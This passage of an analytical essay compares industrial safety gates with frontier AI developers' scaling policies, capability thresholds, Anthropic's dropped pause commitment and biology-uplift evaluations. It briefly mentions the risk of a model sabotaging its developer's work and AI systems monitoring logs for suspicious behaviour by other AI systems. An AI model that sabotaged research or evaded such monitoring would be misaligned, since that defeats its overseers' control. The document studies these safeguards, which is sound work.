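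An auditor who insisted on 1.3 could not have signed. The expert panel did not examine who was responsible for the decision, and accounts of it conflict. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that from 2016 Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates (Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims About Safety* (2022)). Vale denied the allegations but later agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle (the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023)). TÜV SÜD says that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. In early 2023 a Brazilian federal court accepted criminal charges against Vale, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian firm and 16 executives, including 270 counts of aggravated homicide (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's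 *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit*). Accepting the charges opened the case but did not decide guilt.

However those cases end, the auditor was under pressure because Vale commissioned the report and needed the certificate. The audit's central calculation pointed to the danger, but the auditor accepted a lower pass mark than the guidance recommended, which allowed it to issue the certificate. Testing the dam more often would not have fixed this. Someone with no stake in the result should set the pass mark and choose the auditor, much as Norway's finance ministry selects the firms that review public projects.

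Publishing the number would also help. Vale assured investors in its sustainability reports that all of its dams were certified as stable. Investors would have learned far more from seeing 1.09 next to 1.3.

### Did Britain's safety cases make offshore work safer?

Disasters give a biased sample of safety checks, because investigators rarely write long reports about checks that worked. We need to compare accident rates with and without such checks to find out whether they help overall.

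Britain's offshore oil industry is the usual example of safety sign-offs. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain passed regulations in 1992 that required the operator of each installation to write a safety case identifying the major hazards and showing that it had controlled them. The regulator had to accept the case before the installation could operate.

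No British platform has suffered a comparable disaster since, but this is limited evidence that safety improved. The industry had one disaster of that size in the roughly 20 years up to Piper Alpha, a rate of about 5% a year. Even if nothing had improved, there would have been a 17% chance of no such disaster in the 34 years from 1992.

Leaks of oil and gas would be a better measure because they are much more common, and fires like Piper Alpha's begin with a leak. But even a large fall in leaks since 1992 would not show how much the safety cases contributed. Operators also fitted better shutdown valves after Piper Alpha, a new regulator took over offshore safety, and production and the number of people at risk changed. A comparison with another country would control for some of this, but countries also differ in the age of their platforms, their weather and how fully companies report leaks.

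The regime may have helped, or it may mostly have arrived alongside other improvements. The evidence fits both explanations. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, and that nobody has answered the question for most of them.

### Paperwork that confirms what everyone believes

The best-known failure of a safety case is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe.

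The Nimrod's safety case was finished about 18 months before the fire. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*). Haddon-Cave's review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

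At Texas City, Macondo and Brumadinho, a check had turned up a warning, but the Nimrod's safety case missed the key danger, so its managers had no finding to act on. The Nimrod accident was mainly a failure of detection (d in the earlier formula), while the three industrial accidents were mainly failures of stopping (s).

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, thinks the format encourages this kind of failure because someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised her further worry that regulators who read such an argument adopt its authors' mindset instead of challenging it. *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, a paper published by the MIT Energy Initiative, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees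 write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making anything safer.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other complaints about assurance cases: a lack of guidance on building a good argument, dependence on a strong regulator, and difficulty expressing how uncertain the conclusion is.

Defenders have answered Leveson in several ways. Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it too. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors treated it. Both replies are impressions from experienced people. Neither person measured anything, and an assessor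 who shared the authors' assumptions would not notice a bias.

Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Lord Cullen, whose inquiry led to the offshore regime, said that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). That is a fair defence of the idea, but a regulator has to judge the documents companies actually write.

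Macondo suggests that getting rid of safety cases would not remove the bias. The crew had a gauge to read and no long document to defend, and they still persuaded themselves that the test had passed. A better remedy is to assign someone to argue that the system is unsafe, with enough time and access to do so. This would also suit AI developers, some of which have begun to write safety cases.

### Which checks found the problem

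The Macondo test was in one way the best check of the four, because its result depended on the well and not on the crew's beliefs. The crew expected good cement, but the gauge read 1,400 psi. The Nimrod's safety case could not contradict the expectations of the people who wrote it in the same way. Reviewers can usefully ask whether any check could fail even when everyone involved expects it to pass.

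What a test covers also matters. The Deepwater Horizon's crew ran two other kinds of pressure test on the day of the blowout, and the well passed both. Investigators found nothing wrong with how the crew ran or read them, but neither could check the cement at the bottom of the well, which failed. A manager who heard that the well had passed three kinds of test would have had good evidence about the pipes and seals but none about the cement.

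Finding a problem did no good unless someone had to act on it. The Texas City refinery put off repairing a known fault until after the startup. Brazil's stability declarations now seem to have more force. Its mining agency set new safety parameters in August 2019 (Mining Journal's *Vale planning measures increase safety factors* (2019)), and Vale has reported negative declarations for three dams and three dikes, with emergency protocols at several structures (SteelOrbis' *Vale fails to meet safety standards at three dams*). Auditors can evidently refuse to declare a structure stable. However, Vale said these failures would not affect that year's iron-ore production, so they don't show what would happen if a refusal shut down a profitable mine.

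## Setting the threshold and keeping to it

The auditor at Brumadinho accepted a lower factor of safety than the guidance recommended, but engineers agreed on what that term meant. An AI developer has to define a dangerous ability before any model has it. The developer then tests its own models against that definition, which it can later rewrite. A vague threshold leaves room to argue about whether a model has crossed it, just when the company has most to lose by admitting that it has.

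### One threshold at four companies

Several scaling policies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries about this ability because it could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

The table compares Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025). Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026. The other three documents are older, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Anyone judging those gates should therefore check for newer editions.

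| Policy | What crosses the threshold | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Carry out a list of security, monitoring and testing projects, and report on them publicly |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet OpenAI's "High" security standard |
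| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Strengthen security, and make a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
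| Amazon | A model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models | Withhold the model from release until appropriate safeguards are in place |

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold comes closest to something an outsider could check, because it specifies a rate of progress. OpenAI's example is an advance as big as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in about four weeks. But this pace has to last several months before it counts, and three months at five times the 2024 rate would bring 15 months' worth of progress. A superhuman research scientist would also meet the threshold, and might appear sooner, but is much harder to test for.

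Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so two honest people could disagree about the same data. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on a comparison with an imaginary assistant. Amazon's threshold is clearer but may be reached too late. A model that did 95% of the work and left the rest to people would not have replaced them, yet research could run up to 20 times faster.

Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace its researchers has the same weakness, which is presumably why the policy also includes a test of acceleration. The acceleration test is the most carefully defined of the group. A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes ninefold progress. Two normal years bring 81-fold progress, so a doubled rate would bring that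 much in one.

The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. It must also be double the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. These conditions make the threshold precise on paper, but someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.

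Anthropic changed this definition in July 2026. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old rate as the easy ideas ran out, but AI tools kept it at the old rate. AI would then have doubled the pace of research compared with having no AI. Under the July wording, the threshold would still not be met, because progress would be no faster than before. That is a fair reading of a rule meant to catch runaway improvement, but it means that whether the threshold is met can depend on a choice of baseline that few outsiders would notice.

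What each threshold requires, shown in the last column of the table, matters at least as much as its wording. Of these thresholds, only OpenAI's "Critical" requires development to stop. Anthropic's requires the company to work on much stronger security and to log all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Both are useful, but the company can do them while it trains and releases new models.

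Anthropic recommends that every developer at this threshold go further and make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer be able to stop its own chief executive from breaking its rules on using the models. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. Someone who hears that a company has crossed a threshold in its safety policy could easily assume that the stricter recommendations apply.

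### What rivals have to do with it

In heavy industry, much of the pressure to continue a project comes from the money already spent on it. That pressure is weaker at an AI developer's release gate, because a company that waits three months to improve its safeguards still has the model it paid to train. But it may lose customers, staff and influence to a competitor that didn't wait. Competition is therefore the main pressure to release, and developers have written provisions about it into their policies.

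OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If the rival has almost no safeguards, staying more protective requires very little, so most of the protection comes from the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

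Anthropic used to have a similar clause. As Williams and Freund explain, its old policy started with strong safeguards that the company could lower if competitors didn't match them. Under the new policy it starts with weaker ones, and adds stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and wait until it can, unless it loses its lead.
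- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions, and wait until it does.

Suppose three developers are within a few months of each other. Anthropic and one other are careful, and the third publishes nothing about its safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead and no strong evidence about the third company, so neither promise applies. Pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race like this, against a secretive or careless rival. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

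A developer must be open about using its rivals' actions as a reason to proceed. If it believes the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies its own decision partly by what others are doing, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public. It could still release the model after meeting these requirements.

Anyone judging a gate with such a clause therefore also has to know about the developer's competitors, because the published safeguards may last only as long as the least careful serious rival stays behind.

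### How Anthropic's promise to pause came and went

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the safeguards for that level were ready. The policy allowed one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. So for the last 16 months of the promise to pause, another developer's conduct was enough to release Anthropic from it. Williams and Freund note that many people still took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

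Version 2.0 also replaced pre-specified tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic explained that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that rushing made testing worse. It also found that fixed tests went out of date quickly. These are good reasons, but outsiders can spot a missed deadline or a failed pre-specified test much more easily than a weak general argument.

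In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic argued that misuse of its models for chemical or biological weapons was more likely to come from many users bypassing the classifiers than from a few employees stealing a model.

At that time the policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main ways a model with goals of its own might do harm, and to explain how it had reduced those risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, though this was becoming harder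 to rule out.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one based on the old higher threshold, and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The model therefore still received scrutiny, but the new policy removed the lower threshold, which Anthropic was finding hardest to rule out.

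Version 3.0 replaced the promise with two kinds of document. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and must cover the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and its reasons for continuing. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company has since amended the policy four more times, and some of the changes strengthened it. One of these gave a body outside the management the power to demand an external review.

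### What the old policy achieved

Anthropic says the old policy made it build better protection against misuse. To meet the stricter standard, it developed classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other developers have since added similar classifiers.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. In his account, the company had to build a classifier and fit it into its products without slowing them, staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, and partners who sold the models on their own platforms had to run it too. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and a published commitment gave them a common reason to cooperate. Staff who wanted to weaken a protection knew that they might have to explain the change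 in the next public report.

He is less sure about the effect on security. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its models' weights, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was reasonable, but that the company may have neglected more ordinary security work as a result. He is also unsure whether the protection against misuse was worth the effort.

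This account comes from people who wrote and ran the policy. Still, the policy clearly changed something, because the classifiers exist and customers complain when they block too much. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky describes a release that the policy stopped. The gate seems to have worked by giving staff a deadline for a difficult but possible task, which is also how IPA hopes an industrial gate will work.

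### The pressure to find a model safe

Staff generally understood the next set of safeguards in the old policy to require protection from state-backed thieves for models beyond the higher thresholds. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky could see no way to provide this protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

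Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky saw little public benefit in one company pausing, since others would carry on. He described "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but said he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's first statement is easier to believe than his second, because it reflects badly on his employer. People under pressure often misjudge whether they gave in to it, and the crew on the Deepwater Horizon didn't think they were being unreasonable either. Karnofsky was also arguing for a rewrite he had been promoting for a year, and a story of harmful pressure supported his case. But he had little reason to invent it, and his account fits what happens at industrial gates.

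The episode also shows a problem with the formula for the catch rate, c = d × s, which treats detecting a danger and acting on it as separate. A severe consequence can make people reluctant to detect anything. Suppose a policy demands a long pause, staff under this pressure recognise 30% of dangerous models, and managers stop 60% of those. The catch rate is 18%. If under a milder policy staff recognise 60% but managers stop only 30% of those, the catch rate is still 18%. Removing the pressure makes the company's findings more honest, but it makes the public safer only if d rises by a larger factor than s falls.

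Some pressure may remain even without a required pause. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though it may still have been correct.

### An honest correction or a gate that moved

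Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused when it reached a threshold without the right safeguards, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. The third choice was to drop the promise and explain why. They think this was the best choice, since a commitment that a company won't follow in practice mainly misleads people.

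Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still have several worries. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but Anthropic will attract much less attention if it admits to high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway. Other developers may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own performance. They became more positive as they studied the policy, but concluded that its effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how competitors responded.

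In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues instead that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He expects that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way will change the threshold or find another way around it. He would allow rules to become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he would set a much higher bar for changing a rule when an event is about to trigger it.

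The timing of version 3.0 partly supports him. The change was not a sudden response to Opus 4.6, since Karnofsky had pushed for it since February 2025. But he also argued that Anthropic should act before it reached the higher thresholds, which might happen soon, because a last-minute change would look worse. The company therefore changed the rule when it expected the rule to constrain it. This broke no rules, but it meant that the thresholds did not make the company meet the safety requirements attached to them.

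Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. The old promise was probably weaker than it looked, since it had an exception and the company could amend it. Dropping it reduced false confidence among people who had taken it at face value. But it also removed any chance that the promise would force a pause, which Williams and Freund considered a drawback even though they thought the chance was small. Outsiders have more reason to trust the new policy as a description of what Anthropic will do, but less reason to expect it to constrain the company.

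A developer that wanted to keep both advantages could make its rules easy to tighten and slow to loosen. For example, it could wait six months after publishing a weaker threshold before applying it, and judge any model already in training by the old threshold. The developer could still update its policy as knowledge improved, but a weaker threshold would take effect too late to help the next launch.

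### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

In its Risk Report of August 2026, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the new policy's threshold.

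Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, when the threshold requires 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

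Liang's students treated a minimum as a target in near misses like this one. Anthropic's new definition had also taken effect on 8 July, a week before the date the report covered. The public record doesn't show whether the old wording would have given a different answer. A company in this position could settle the question by publishing its result under both definitions.

On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in another amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because the policy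 counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has seen.

This counts in Anthropic's favour. It declared the threshold met when it could still have argued otherwise, rather than waiting for firmer data. By the time a trend shows up in test results, the research that produced it is months old. The decision is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that people judge more candidly when a finding doesn't force the company to stop. However, investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company's lawyers may have influenced the decision as much as its safety policy did. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

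Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

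Meeting the threshold triggered the projects in the table but did not trigger a delay. Anthropic had made progress on some of these projects. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers, on 6 October, almost three months early. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said that it was still "evaluating the implications".

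The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported came twenty days later. The threshold may or may not have influenced that decision. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up a developer's own research, and a pause in releases does little by itself to reduce that danger, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

### Limits that competitors would share

If competition makes it hard for one company to stop, a limit on all companies might work better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily.

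On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

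This is a stage gate for a whole industry, and it would directly address the main source of momentum. A developer that stopped at a shared limit would lose much less to its rivals, because they would have to stop there too. Clauses about careless competitors would matter less for the same reason. But every serious competitor would have to join, and each would need to know that the others were complying, which requires a measure they all accept.

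OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the N words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If that probability rose to one in eight, its perplexity would fall to 8. A limit would presumably be a minimum perplexity, and a developer would have to show its safeguards before going below it.

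Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can compute with little processing. A developer can also track it during training and see that the model is nearing a limit before spending the whole training budget, which is when industrial gates are most useful. Companies would still have to agree on which text to use and, because different models divide text into different pieces, on a common unit for counting it.

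Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for completing tasks, as reinforcement learning does, can make it much better at programming or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

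Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection is valid regardless. A limit on perplexity alone would be easier to test than any threshold in the table, but less closely tied to the danger. It could still be useful as an early trigger if a low value required a developer to run fuller tests and a high value never counted as a pass. Developers would then gain less from gaming the measure, since keeping perplexity high would not exempt them from the other tests.

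## Measuring whether a model has crossed the threshold

Most capability thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, so they are harder to check than perplexity, which anyone with access to the model can compute. A developer can't let someone build a weapon to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the developer has to run safer tests and argue that the results carry over to the real danger.

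### From test scores to a rule-out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in February, makes this argument for chemical and biological weapons. It involves roughly five steps:

1. Describe the threat. Anthropic worries most about individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to make a known biological weapon. It expects this to take months and dozens of questions to the model, so the tests have to measure sustained help.
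2. Choose proxy tasks, which need similar skills but are safe to set. Anthropic uses virology questions, planning exercises that the model does by itself, and a trial in which people draft a plan for acquiring a weapon.
3. Compare the results with what people can do. A score of 48% on the virology questions means little until one knows that human experts scored 22%. Testers can also compare people who have the model with people who don't.
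4. Set the pass mark some way below the danger. This leaves a safety margin, because testers may not have found the best way to use the model, and customers may build better tools around it after release.
5. Weigh the evidence. Specialists question the model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. The company then decides whether everything together supports a rule-out.

Anthropic admits that it is hard to judge the real danger from the results. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters when someone has good written instructions.

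### Biology tests that disagreed

The February report compares Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model Anthropic kept under its baseline safeguards, with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the stricter safeguards. Anthropic did not run every test on both, so some figures come from related models.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.6 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of people drafting a weapons plan | 1.70 times the score without AI | 2.53 times (tested on Opus 4) | Stricter safeguards at 2.8 times |
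| Second multi-step virology task | 0.635 | 0.912 | Stricter safeguards at 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 39.7% (tested on Sonnet 3.7) | 48.3% | Human experts, 22.1% |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Below people, narrowly on three sets | Above people on all four | Human score |

Participants in the planning trial had two days, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their work. People with only the internet scored 25%. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, below the 70% needed to reach the pass mark. All of them made errors that would have ruined the plan.

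The uncertainty makes that result less reassuring. Anthropic gives the 63% a margin of 13 points either way, so the true multiple could be between about 2 and 3. Sonnet 4's score of 42%, with a margin of 11 points, stays well below the line even at the top of its range. The test was therefore inconclusive for the stronger model, though fairly clear for Sonnet 4.

On the virology questions, Sonnet 3.7 scored far above the experts, yet Anthropic had decided that the model didn't need the stricter safeguards. Beating experts at these questions evidently doesn't make a model dangerous, so comparing its score with theirs does little to help decide where danger begins.

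Anthropic's policy in 2025 required the stricter safeguards for a model that had reached the threshold, or that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, though it had not determined that the model needed them. It had been able to clearly rule out that need for every earlier model, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the model's biological knowledge had improved. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the baseline safeguards.

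The company could do this quickly because it had prepared. Anthropic began work on the stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, while its newest model still didn't require them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that even an extensive laboratory trial it had supported had not settled the question.

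### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic didn't name the trial, but one published that month fits the description. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI chatbots, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

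The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers decided in advance that the main measure would be whether a participant completed three tasks that model the central steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

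Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) managed all three. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, completion was more common in the AI group for 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were worst at assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

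The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference, more than two and a half times the rate without AI, so the trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate.

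Tests at a computer are easier to organise. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background did programming tasks. But such studies leave out the laboratory work, where participants in the other trial had the most trouble.

### Results that arrive too late

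Nearly eight months passed between the first session of the laboratory trial and its publication on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic named this delay as a main reason such studies leave the matter unsettled, because stronger models are available before the results are.

The size of the problem depends on how fast models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon on software tasks has doubled about every four months. At that rate it almost quadruples during an eight-month study. Models may improve more slowly at biology than at software, but a gatekeeper who relied on the trial in February would have been using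 evidence about much weaker models.

Reassuring results go out of date faster than worrying ones. If a trial shows that a model helped novices, a stronger successor very probably helps them too, but if the trial found no help, the successor might still provide it and has not been tested. This is another reason to add safeguards readily and remove them slowly.

Slow trials could still help if developers used them to calibrate quick tests. If three or four models had each been through a laboratory trial, developers could see which test scores go with real help in the lab, then use that to judge the next model on the day it finished training. The 2025 trial is poorly suited to this because participants could switch between several companies' models. It also provides only one data point, and each further trial takes months.

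### Sixteen opinions about a researcher's job

Tests of research ability need no laboratory, but they also had problems. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then the lower of its two AI-research thresholds. Anthropic tested the model on two internal sets of research tasks. It reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most of the first set. On the second it scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6 that the test's designer had set for ruling out that ability.

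Neither set could still show that the model was below the threshold, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who were asked whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vaguely defined task for a week and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities.

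METR went through the survey in detail and thought it provided little evidence. Its main objections, from METR's review, were these:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and did not do the same with the people whose answers implied less risk.
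- The survey's opening told staff that it was a main input to the rule-out, and a heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- METR had learned from its own trials with programmers that people are bad at judging how much AI affects their work.

Following up with only one side can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that eight of the 16 believe the model meets the threshold and eight don't, but two people in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The mistakes cancel out, so the first count is eight yes and eight no. If the company then corrects only the two who wrongly said yes, the count becomes six yes and ten no. Following up with everyone would have corrected all four mistakes and left the count at eight each.

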